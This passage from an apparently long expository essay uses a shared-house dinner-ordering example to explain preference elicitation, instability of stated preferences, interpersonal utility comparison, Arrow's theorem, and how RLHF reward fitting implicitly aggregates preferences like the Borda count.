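If the assistant were ordering only for Ana, it could have stopped asking once she said Thai. A joint decision can also depend on how she ranks places she wouldn't order from herself. Suppose the house uses the three-two-one points system from the earlier example, and the other four housemates' rankings haven't changed. Together, those four give the diner eight points, sushi seven, pizza six and Thai three.

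If the assistant knew only that Thai was Ana's favourite, it couldn't tell which place would win. Sushi would win with nine points if she ranked it second, pizza third and the diner last, but the diner would win with nine if she ranked pizza second, the diner third and sushi last. The assistant needs to know how she ranks sushi against the diner. Her log already includes that comparison, and the diner wins under all five orderings that fit the log, so under this rule the assistant didn't need to ask her anything.

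Different questions matter under other rules. If the house counts first choices, the assistant needs to ask "Thai or diner?", because pizza wins if Ana says Thai and ties with the diner if she says the diner. If the house wants a place that would beat every other in a majority vote, the assistant should ask "pizza or diner?". The diner beats Thai and sushi whatever Ana thinks, but the other four people split two against two between the diner and pizza, so Ana's answer decides between them. This question matters most for this rule even though it is the least informative about Ana's ordering.

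The number of questions grows quickly. With four places, three comparisons are enough to find one person's favourite and five to find their full ranking, so the assistant might need 25 to find everyone's ranking in the house. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reports Conitzer and Sandholm's proof that, for *n* people and *m* options, many common voting rules need on the order of $mn\log m$ comparisons in the worst case, about as many as it takes to find everyone's full ranking. Finding a compromise can also take many comparisons. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proves that at least on the order of *mn* can be necessary to find an option in the proportional veto core, a set that excludes anything a person ranks near the bottom.

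Many real cases need fewer questions than the worst case. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, studied an assistant that asks people for their favourite, then their next favourite, and so on. They compared the number of questions it asks with the smallest number that would have revealed the winner in hindsight. When the rule counts first choices, asking everyone for their favourite takes at most about twice the minimum, and no method can guarantee better. For the points system, they found a method that stays within a multiple of the minimum, and this multiple grows with the square root of the number of options. For any rule that always elects the option that beats every other in majority votes, if there is one, the multiple grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever the method.

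One of Shah and Yu's methods asks fewer questions by skipping anyone who has already named every option that could still win, since the rest of that person's ranking can't change the result. In a shared house, if only the diner and pizza could still win and Ben had already named both, an assistant would have no reason to ask him about Thai.

### When the question shapes the answer

All these calculations assume that Ana has an ordering and reports it correctly. But people's answers can change with the wording of a question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the question could bring people's comparisons closer to the model of judgement that an algorithm assumed. This effect was significant only for some models in some settings, and training people to follow a particular model had a stronger effect.

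Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistent answers in existing data. One participant in PRISM rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated the harmfulness of various requests from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases but were within 15 points in 70.8 per cent, so most answers were reasonably stable. The instability in PRISM may also help explain why Chen and colleagues gained so little from personal information.

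Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several reasons for such changes. The person may have no preference and answer only because someone asked, which is plausible for the greeting. Or the person may form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One participant twice rated a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The ratings were 87 and 54, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention alone doesn't seem to explain them. Classifying individual cases still requires judgement, since a careless answer and a missing preference can look the same.

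Psychologists found systematic changes of this kind long before language models. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes a study in which visitors to a Las Vegas casino chose between a bet with a high chance of a modest win and a bet with a low chance of a large one, and also said how much money they would accept to give up each bet. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when setting a price, because both are amounts of money. When the prizes were instead things such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the overall rate of these reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

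Economists who doubted these results tried larger payoffs and clearer instructions, but the reversals persisted. Later studies eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An assistant that asks Ana which place she would choose might get a different ordering than if it asks how much she would pay for each. If she formed both preferences while answering, she may have had no earlier ordering for either method to recover. Her preference would then be indeterminate, and more answers of either kind wouldn't change that.

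Asking people to explain their choices is not a reliable check. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained why. On 200 trials, the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They failed to report the swap 91 per cent of the time, and some defended the rejected response in detail. The texts were unfamiliar and people couldn't see the two side by side, so Ana would be more likely to notice a burger in place of her curry. But if the assistant misrecorded one of her comparisons and asked her to explain it, she might give a sensible reason for preferring the option she had rejected.

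Preferences that people form while deciding may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that these shifts in preference had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If Ana came to prefer pizza to the diner only while answering on Monday, the assistant would need to ask her again on Friday.

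## Putting several people's preferences on one scale

Suppose the assistant has asked enough questions to know how strongly Ana and Ben each feel about each of the four places relative to the other three. When they disagree on a Friday, it still has to judge whether one of them would gain more than the other would lose. This judgement is an interpersonal comparison, and the assistant can't get it from their answers because each person's answers only compare the places with one another.

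### What choices between lotteries measure

The gamble method that measured how much Ana likes sushi works only if a person's choices between lotteries meet three conditions, which List (2002) states in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*. First, the person must have a complete and transitive ranking of the lotteries. Second, if Ana prefers Thai to pizza and pizza to sushi, she must prefer some lottery between Thai and sushi to pizza, and prefer pizza to some other lottery between Thai and sushi. Third, if she prefers Thai to pizza, she must also prefer a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of Thai to an otherwise identical lottery with a 30 per cent chance of pizza.

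In this section, Ben's tastes are different from before. He likes the diner best, then sushi, then Thai, then pizza. If we set the diner at 1 and pizza at 0, his choices imply a value of 0.5 for sushi and 0.1 for Thai. The 0.5 means that he likes sushi as much as a coin toss between the diner and pizza.

His choices leave little freedom to change these numbers. Squaring them would keep the same ranking, but sushi would fall to 0.25 while the coin toss stayed at 0.5, which wrongly implies that he prefers the coin toss. The only changes that fit all his choices between lotteries have the form

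$$u'_{\text{Ben}}(x)=a+b\,u_{\text{Ben}}(x),\qquad b>0$$

The number *a* moves the zero of Ben's scale and *b* changes its unit. If *b* is 10, sushi and the coin toss are both worth 5, and Ben behaves exactly as before. Studying how noisily he chooses wouldn't help, for the same reason that Dev's 71 per cent couldn't show how much the gym mattered to him.

If the assistant adds Ana's and Ben's numbers for each place, the choice of zero doesn't affect how the places rank, because adding 3 to all of Ben's numbers raises every place's total by 3. The choice of unit can change the ranking, because multiplying Ben's numbers by 10 gives his wishes ten times as much weight in the total.

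### One pair of people, two dinners

A normalisation is a rule for choosing each person's scale. The simplest is the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Another divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the numbers typically lie from their average.

| | Ana | Ben | Total, zero-one | Total, divided by standard deviation |
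|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 1 | 0.1 | **1.10** | 2.36 |
| Pizza | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Diner | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | **2.65** |
| Sushi | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.27 |

The assistant would order Thai under the zero-one rule and go to the diner under the rule that divides each person's numbers by their standard deviation. Ana's numbers all lie near the ends of her scale, so their standard deviation is 0.48, compared with 0.39 for Ben's. Dividing by these figures raises Ben's weight relative to Ana's by a factor of 1.21.

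A much smaller change would have been enough. If Ben's zero-one numbers have *k* times the weight of Ana's, Thai scores 1 + 0.1*k* and the diner scores 0.05 + *k*, so the diner wins once *k* exceeds about 1.06.

Developers make similar decisions when they train an AI system on many people's preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes learning a single reward function for a varied population as adding up the users' utilities. According to *MPO* (2025), most work on training with several sets of preferences rescales the learned rewards to keep training stable, and several projects use the mean and standard deviation to do this. Rescaling also affects how much each group's preferences count, even when developers do it for technical reasons.

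### What a fair scale would equalise

Someone might use the zero-one rule because they believe the gap between the best and worst place is as large for Ana as for Ben. Or they might accept that the gaps differ but think it unfair for the person with the strongest feelings to decide every dinner. Or they might think there is no fact about whose feelings are stronger, and want a scale that both could accept. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* separates these aims and doesn't choose among them. The first depends on evidence, while the other two require a reason to think one scale fairer than another.

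List reports an argument by Daniel Hausman for the zero-one rule. If utility is just the satisfaction of preferences, each person's top option fully satisfies their preferences and their bottom option doesn't satisfy them at all. But Hausman also held that utility in this sense is not what utilitarians need for moral purposes. The rule would give someone who barely cares about dinner the same range as someone who cares a great deal.

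Amartya Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical. One such rule gives each person's worst option 0 and makes their numbers add up to 1. Under this rule the diner beats Thai by 0.65 to 0.56. The normalisation paper replies that such a rule treats mirror-image preferences unequally. Someone who loves one place and is indifferent among the other three would give their favourite 1, while someone who hates one place and likes the other three equally would give each of those three only a third.

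The paper tentatively favours the standard deviation, on the grounds that it gives everyone an equal say. Someone who was indifferent among all four places would have no influence on the total, so we can measure a person's say by how far their numbers are from being equal. For Ben, the closest set of equal numbers is 0.4 for every place, which is his average. His numbers differ from it by 0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and −0.4. We square these differences, average them and take the square root to get his standard deviation, 0.39.

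This argument depends on how we measure distance. Using the gap between the best and worst options gives the zero-one rule again. Using the average distance from the median gives a third scale, on which the diner wins by 2.96 to 2.39. The paper argues for the ordinary straight-line distance partly because it gives the space of possible preferences a well-behaved geometry. That is a reasonable mathematical reason, but it isn't clear that it should determine Ana's dinner.

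All these scales also depend on which options the assistant counts. Suppose a steakhouse opens. Ana puts it as far below sushi as sushi is below Thai, and Ben likes it as much as sushi. On Ana's new zero-one scale, Thai is still 1 but the diner rises from 0.05 to 0.525. The diner now beats Thai by 1.525 to 1.1. Neither person has changed their mind about the original four places, and nobody would have picked the steakhouse. According to the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation avoids this problem entirely unless it ignores unanimous preferences or makes one person a dictator.

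The assistant could base the scale on every dinner it might ever have to order, instead of only tonight's options. Some nights could then matter more to Ana and others more to Ben. The broader scale would also prevent cycles in the group's ranking. When only two places are open, the zero-one rule gives everyone a 1 and a 0, so adding the numbers is just a majority vote. With three people, one majority can prefer Thai to pizza, another pizza to the diner, and a third the diner to Thai. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every method that resets the scale for each set of options can produce such cycles. It therefore favours the broader scale, though it acknowledges that this scale would often be hard to use. The assistant would have to know how Ana and Ben feel about all possible dinners and decide how much each dinner should count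 in setting the scale.

### Whether evidence could settle the comparison

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that introspection can't show one person what another feels, so we can't compare their satisfactions. He concluded that such comparisons were normative and had no scientific content. But he still thought that normative analysis had an important role in economics (Pivato, 2010, *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*). In a comment first published in 1938, he described the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist as very slender (Robbins, 1997, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

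Introspection alone is a weak basis for Robbins's conclusion, because Ana can't learn by introspection that Ben prefers the diner to sushi either, yet she can learn it from his choices. William Stanley Jevons had already given a stronger argument. He wrote that one mind might, for all we know, be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that nobody could ever find out if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion. The formula with *a* and *b* shows that choices can't reveal such a difference.

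John Harsanyi thought other evidence could help. He argued in 1955 that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, it is bad scientific method to assume a hidden difference between them. So we should assume that people with similar preferences and expressive reactions get the same utilities from similar situations.

List examines how much an ideal record of people's faces, voices and brain activity could show about how their utilities compare. Suppose Ana and Ben smile equally broadly when their favourite food arrives. The usual account is that they are equally pleased. A sceptic can multiply Ben's utilities by ten and claim that he shows only a tenth as much of what he feels, which fits every smile just as well. To rule this out, we have to assume that everyone converts utility into observable signs in the same way.

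Harsanyi's principle is a good reason not to treat Ben as ten times more sensitive when nothing suggests that he is, but it helps less when people differ. If Ben smiles twice as broadly as Ana, he might be happier or just more expressive. Because they differ in this way, the principle gives no grounds for inferring that their feelings are equal.

List compares the problem to one the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about translation. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and either translation would fit everything the speakers say if the linguist adjusted the rest of the dictionary to match. Quine concluded that no fact determines which is correct. People still translate successfully because they rely on conventions and prefer simpler dictionaries.

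List argues that the evidence underdetermines comparisons between people in the same way, and that these comparisons are indeterminate if there is also no fact about which one is right. In either case, the assistant can still make comparisons by adopting the assumption about visible signs as a working principle, or by giving certain situations normative significance. For example, it could stipulate that going from no dinner to one's favourite dinner is an equal gain for everyone. Together with each person's choices between lotteries, this would settle the units. The zero-one rule similarly treats going from one's worst restaurant to one's best as an equal gain for everyone.

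List is right that a comparison can have a reasoned basis even if evidence doesn't determine it, but different stipulations can change which dinner is chosen. Suppose going without dinner is worth −1 on Ana's original scale and −0.2 on Ben's. Ana's gain from no dinner to Thai is then 2, and Ben's from no dinner to the diner is 1.2. Treating these gains as equal gives Ben's numbers 1.67 times the weight of Ana's, so the diner wins. The comparison with translation is also limited, because the choice between two scales that fit Ana's and Ben's behaviour can change who is disappointed, while a traveller can do equally well with either of two dictionaries that fit everything the speakers say.

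Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, asks whether Harsanyi's principle gives us any reason to think there is a fact about how different people's preferences compare. He starts from Richard Jeffrey's example of Adam, who loves clam chowder and finds tomato soup repulsive, and his sister Eve, who mildly prefers tomato. They agree to have chowder. According to Rossi, this shows that the children believe their preferences are comparable, but they could be wrong. Their agreement might rest instead on a shared view of what is fair, or on a judgement that Adam has better reasons for his preference.

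Rossi considers three possible advantages of assuming comparability:

- **Explanatory power.** The strength of Adam's preference for chowder over tomato helps explain what he does. How it compares with the strength of Eve's preference adds nothing to the explanation of either child's behaviour.
- **Parsimony.** A theory that gives both people the same feelings makes fewer assumptions than one with a hidden difference. But a theory that says nothing about how their feelings compare makes fewer still.
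- **Simplicity.** Comparable utilities make joint decisions easier, but Rossi thinks we value this only because it helps us reach fair decisions. The justification is then normative.

The last two replies are fairly convincing, but the first proves less than it seems to. There is a fact about whether Adam or Eve is taller, even though each child's own height, not the comparison, explains what that child can reach. If the strength of a preference were a physical quantity that worked the same way in every brain, it could be comparable between people in the same way. List describes this possibility but takes no position on whether suitable measurements exist. Rossi's argument therefore doesn't rule out a factual basis for comparison, although it does show that behaviour alone gives us little reason to believe in one.

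Rossi also rejects an argument based on the work of Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret other people only by assuming that their minds are broadly like ours. On one reading, this makes their preferences comparable with ours from the start. Rossi replies that to understand Ben, we need to assume that he holds some of his preferences more strongly than others, but not that they are stronger or weaker than Ana's.

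Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, argues that sceptics about such comparisons demand certainty when justified belief is enough. Suppose ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string, and seven say their red piece is longer. With no other information, we should believe that the red pieces are longer in total, although one student might have cut an enormous piece of blue. His main premise is that we should treat everyone's evidence equally unless we have a reason not to. He defends it either as good method or as a moral requirement of equal concern.

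The string example shows how to reason about a total that we can't measure. But string has a length whether or not anyone measures it, and sceptics doubt that welfare has a similar unmeasured value on a scale shared between people. Coakley replies that we may be able to treat overall welfare as what we get by combining everyone's information without bias, so it needn't exist independently. Even then, treating people equally doesn't always settle the choice. Ana ranks Thai first and the diner third, while Ben ranks them the other way round. Their rankings support both places equally, so the choice depends on whose preference is stronger, and comparing that again requires a common scale.

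### Looking for a common unit

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) base their unit of utility on something outside people's minds, a standard change that everyone welcomes, such as an extra dollar. Making this change to two options must not alter anyone's preference between them. People's utilities are then comparable if the change always adds exactly 1 for everyone. They prove that a planner who uses only the comparisons this unit allows must add up the utilities, given some standard conditions such as treating people alike and respecting unanimous preferences.

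Money is the most familiar candidate for a common scale, but Pivato (2009) objects in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that it favours the rich, to whom each dollar usually matters less. If Ben is wealthy, he might offer more for the diner than Ana offers for Thai, even if she cares more about the result.

Changes to a lottery can also serve as the unit. Ana and Ben both prefer the diner to sushi, so both gain if we replace a chance of sushi with an equal chance of the diner. Replacing sushi entirely is worth 0.05 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. If we count that gain as 1 for each of them, we multiply Ana's numbers by 20 and Ben's by 2, and Thai beats the diner by 20.2 to 3. Both would also gain from replacing sushi with a coin toss between Thai and the diner, which is worth 0.525 to Ana and 0.05 to Ben. If we count this gain as 1 instead, the diner beats Thai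 by 20.1 to 3.9.

For any positive weights on Ana's and Ben's preferences, some change that both would welcome makes those weights come out as equal units, so the theory doesn't rule out any of them. It can be more restrictive in larger and more varied groups, and it provides no common unit when no change would please everyone. When several units are available, Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between them requires further economic or normative considerations. They also don't claim that their utilities measure what people feel.

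Their results do show how some well-known rules are related. When everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes, one choice of unit leads to the zero-one rule. Another leads to the Nash rule, which multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome instead of adding them. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten then multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same.

With the Nash rule, the assistant no longer has to choose a unit, but it has to choose the zero from which it measures each person's gains, and that choice can change which restaurant wins. If we multiply Ana's and Ben's gains over their own least favourite restaurants, Thai beats the diner by 0.1 to 0.05. If we instead measure their gains from having no dinner, which was −1 for Ana and −0.2 for Ben, the diner wins by 1.26 to 0.6.

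### How far rough comparisons go

Sen thought that some comparisons between people were obvious even if precise ones were impossible. For example, he thought that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was clearly smaller than the losses of all the other Romans. He proposed giving each person a range of weights instead of a single weight. One outcome ranks above another only if it has the higher weighted total for every combination of weights in the range. If the order changes with the weights, the two outcomes remain unranked.

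Ana and Ben both prefer Thai to pizza and the diner to sushi, so the assistant can rank those pairs without weights. Suppose it believes that Ben's zero-one numbers should get between half and twice the weight of Ana's. It can then also rank Thai above sushi, because sushi would win only if Ben had more than 2.5 times Ana's weight. But it can't rank Thai against the diner, because they tie when Ben has 1.06 times Ana's weight, which is within the range. If a bad dinner gave Ben a migraine and only mildly disappointed Ana, a reasonable range might be 2 to 20. The assistant could then choose the diner without knowing the exact weight.

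Pivato develops a similar idea without starting from numerical utilities. He imagines that Zara and her family are healthy and safe, while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp or dying of a haemorrhagic fever. Almost any account of well-being implies that Zara is better off. Such comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on emergency medical care.

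Pivato also argues that people compare different minds whenever they think about their own past or future. Someone deciding whether to have therapy for depression must compare the person they are with the person they might become, whose wishes could be quite different. This is good evidence that people can compare some different states of mind. It is weaker evidence that Ana can compare herself with Ben, because she remembers being her younger self but has never been Ben. To extend comparisons to other people, Pivato suggests assuming that people can judge those who are psychologically similar to them, then joining many of these local judgements into a larger ordering. This works only if the local judgements are accurate and consistent with one another.

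Without any way to compare one person's gains with another's, an economist can reject an outcome only if another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Pivato (2009) shows that even very weak assumptions about how people's gains compare can rule out many more outcomes.

Some pairs remain unranked, and Pivato gives two interpretations of these gaps. There may be a complete, true ordering of everyone's well-being that we know only in part, or there may be no fact about the missing comparisons. He doubts that anyone could say whether Zara or Juan was better off if they lived in similar comfort, and Ana and Ben are in much the same position on most Fridays. If a true ordering exists, better evidence might narrow the range of weights until it excluded 1.06. If it doesn't, evidence can narrow the range only so far, and there may be no fact about whether Thai or the diner would do Ana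 and Ben more good in total.

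## Combining several orderings into one

An assistant that uses only each housemate's ranking of the restaurants can choose a dinner for the whole house without comparing one person's gains with another's. There are many ways to combine the rankings, and they can produce different choices. Suppose the sushi bar is closed one Friday and the housemates' tastes have changed.

| | First | Second | Third |
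|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | diner | Thai | pizza |
| Dev and Elif | Thai | pizza | diner |

### Four rules

Majority comparison ranks one place above another if more people prefer it. Three of the five housemates prefer the diner to Thai, and the same three prefer it to pizza, so the diner comes first. An option that beats every other one is called a Condorcet winner.

The Borda count is the points system from the earlier examples. Each person gives a place one point for every place they rank below it. Thai gets seven points, the diner six and pizza two, so Thai comes first.

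The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's utilities on a common scale. Suppose the assistant uses the zero-one scale, and Thai is worth *t* to each of the three people who like the diner best. The diner scores 3 and Thai scores 2 + 3*t*, so Thai wins if *t* is more than a third. Borda gives the same result as this sum when everyone's middle option is worth half.

Maximin chooses the place where the worst-off person does best. Thai wins on the zero-one scale for any positive *t* because it is nobody's last choice, while the diner is the last choice of two people and pizza of three. Thai might lose on another scale, because maximin depends on whether Ana would be worse off with Thai than Dev would be at the diner. To use maximin, the assistant must compare how well off people end up, whereas the sum requires comparing their gains and losses.

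Now suppose the pizzeria closes too. With only two places left, the diner wins under Borda by three points to two. Thai won earlier only because pizza was available, even though nobody ranked pizza first. Thai got five points for being ranked above pizza, and the diner got only three.

Counting those points has some merit. Dev and Elif rank another restaurant between Thai and the diner, while the other three rank the two next to each other, which is some evidence that Dev and Elif care more about the difference. But this evidence is weak because it depends on which other restaurants happen to deliver. Suppose the pizzeria reopens and so does a second diner, which everyone ranks just below the first. The original diner now beats Thai by eleven points to nine, although the assistant has learned almost nothing about anyone's tastes from the second diner.

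### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that problems of this kind are hard to avoid. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

- The rule accepts every combination of complete and transitive rankings, and always produces a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
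- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all four conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options.

Majority comparison gives up the first condition, because it doesn't always produce a transitive ranking. Three people are enough to show this.

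| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thai | pizza | diner |
| Ben | diner | Thai | pizza |
| Chloe | pizza | diner | Thai |

Ana and Ben prefer Thai to pizza, Ana and Chloe prefer pizza to the diner, and Ben and Chloe prefer the diner to Thai. Each person's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the assistant held a vote between two places and then put the winner against the third, the third would always win, so the assistant could decide where they eat by choosing the order of the votes.

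*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever no option beats all the others, there must be a cycle. But a cycle doesn't always prevent a clear result. If the sushi bar reopened and all three people liked it best, it would win despite the cycle among the other places. Some patterns of taste rule cycles out. If the places ran from mildest to spiciest and everyone preferred places closer to their own ideal, majorities couldn't form a cycle. The table doesn't fit this pattern, because the middle place would be nobody's last choice and every place in the table is someone's.

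Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, including Arrow's version, which concerns changes in people's rankings rather than closures. If Ana, Ben and Chloe from the five-housemate example came to prefer pizza to Thai, the diner would have six points, pizza five and Thai four. The diner would move from below Thai to above it, even though nobody had changed their mind about those two. The textbook chapter from Stanford describes a weaker condition that Borda does meet, under which the result may also depend on how many options each person ranks between the two being compared.

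The utilitarian sum and maximin avoid the theorem because they use more information than rankings. If utilities are on a fixed common scale, how either rule compares two places doesn't depend on any others. But somebody has to supply the scale, and if it is reset whenever the menu changes, the comparison again depends on the other options. An assistant that always ordered what Dev wanted would meet every condition except the last.

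### How pooled comparisons choose a rule

Developers who train a language model on many people's judgements also use an aggregation rule, often without announcing or even choosing one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the language model to give answers with higher scores. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an option *x* with score *r*(*x*) beats *y* with probability

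$$P(x\succ y)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(y)}}=\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β set to 1. It suits one person who sometimes makes mistakes. When developers fit it to pooled comparisons, they treat disagreement between people as if it were one person's noise.

Suppose the assistant asks the five housemates about each pair of places equally often and then discards their names. The scores that best fit the pooled answers are 1.55 for Thai, 1.24 for the diner and 0 for pizza.

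| Comparison | Housemates who agree | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| diner over Thai | 60% | 42% |
| diner over pizza | 60% | 78% |
| Thai over pizza | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model wrongly predicts that the majority prefers Thai to the diner. More data wouldn't correct this, because three scores can't reproduce all three percentages. The fit only matches the sum of each place's win rates. Thai's predicted win rates are 58 and 82 per cent and its actual ones are 40 and 100 per cent, and both pairs add up to 140.

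This holds in general. At the best fit, a small change in any score no longer improves the predictions, which means that for every option *x*

$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(x)-r(z)\big)=\sum_z P_{\text{pool}}(x\succ z)$$

where $P_{\text{pool}}$ is the share of people who prefer *x* to *z*, and a comparison of *x* with itself counts as a half. The right-hand side is the Borda score, apart from a constant and a change of scale. The left-hand side rises whenever *r*(*x*) rises. An option with a higher fitted score must therefore have a higher Borda score, and the other way round.

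Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for preference data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on rating tournament players in 1929. The result has several conditions:

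- There are unlimited comparisons, and the people who make them are a random sample of the group.
- Every pair comes up equally often. If some options come up more than others, wins against those options count for more. In the house, the diner would overtake Thai if pizza made up less than a fifth of the places that the assistant drew for comparison.
- Every option can have any score, whatever the scores of the others.
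- A best-fitting set of finite scores exists, or the method adds a small penalty for large scores to guarantee one.

Real reward models don't meet the third condition, because they calculate scores from features that many answers share. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that a fitted model can therefore score the answer everyone prefers below the alternative, which Borda never does. This can happen when the features that matter for that pair matter more for other comparisons.

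Small decisions about the data can also change the rule. Many developers replace split judgements with the majority's answer before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns Borda into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The diner wins two contests, Thai one and pizza none, so this step would change the choice to the diner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each comparison.

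The problem of the second diner also arises with language models, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-copies in the data can change the scores of other answers. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, which requires the developer to decide how to measure similarity.

Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and others hate. Critics say this rewards blandness. That may be a good thing for a shared dinner, and Dev and Elif would certainly think so. The objection to the training method is that it favours broadly acceptable answers without anyone having considered whether it should.

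### How much average utility the comparisons can hide

Neither Borda nor majority comparison reliably finds the option with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the grant. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but answers that mention it lose most comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

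They proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. The fitted scores do rank options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Advice about the Pell Grant doesn't meet that condition, because people disagree about it far more than about other advice.

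Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad the loss can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility available divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means that people could end up with a fifth of what was possible. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, every method has a distortion of at least about

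$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to β/2 when β is large. The bound therefore gets worse as β rises and people choose less noisily. As with Dev and the gym, errors carry information about the strength of a preference, and people who never make any don't reveal it.

The proof uses a population like the following one, with β set to 10. About 9 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special option and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.02 from every option except the special one, which gives them nothing. The minority almost always choose the special option when it comes up, and the others choose it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits evenly. The special option has about five times the average utility of any other, but the data don't show which option it is.

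The bound depends on the strong assumptions that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone compares options according to their own Bradley–Terry model with the same β. The shared β puts people's utilities on one scale, so if Ana simply chose more carefully than Ben, the model would count her preferences as stronger. The bound covers every possible method only if each person makes one comparison. If people make more, it still applies to methods, including Borda, that rarely choose an option that loses every majority contest.

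Standard training with RLHF does worse than the best possible method. When nothing restricts how far training can move the model from its starting point, RLHF picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is then at least about β for large β and at most about β²/4. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper limit to about β for people who give full rankings, which is a drop from 25 to 10 when β is 10. They found the same limit for Copeland. Counting first choices does much worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with β until the number of options limits it.

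This reverses an older result. When people always rank options exactly by their utilities, and each person's utilities add up to 1, counting first choices has the lowest distortion of any non-random rule, while the distortion of Borda and Copeland has no upper limit. How the rules compare therefore depends heavily on the assumptions about people's errors.

In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues constructed cases where this penalty makes RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. Those cases require training comparisons that look very different from the model's original outputs. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the original paper, examines that mismatch and defends RLHF as a decent way to serve users on average.

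Such losses can also arise without disagreement between people. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat the questions a model receives as voters and its ways of answering as candidates. They proved that any training method can end up far below the best achievable utility, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The possible shortfall grows with the square root of the number of ways of answering.

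An assistant for five known people is in a better position than these results suggest, because it can ask each person many questions and keep their answers separate. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first option is better under maximin. With one anonymous comparison per person, nobody could tell an indifferent population from an evenly split one. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences.

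### Lotteries and the worst-off group

When majorities form a cycle, a majority would prefer something else to any single choice. A maximal lottery instead chooses at random, using probabilities defined by a game. Two players each name a place, and a player's payoff is the number of people who prefer that player's place minus the number who prefer the opponent's. The lottery's probabilities are those that let a player do at least as well as the opponent on average, whatever the opponent names. In the three-person cycle, each place has a one in three chance.

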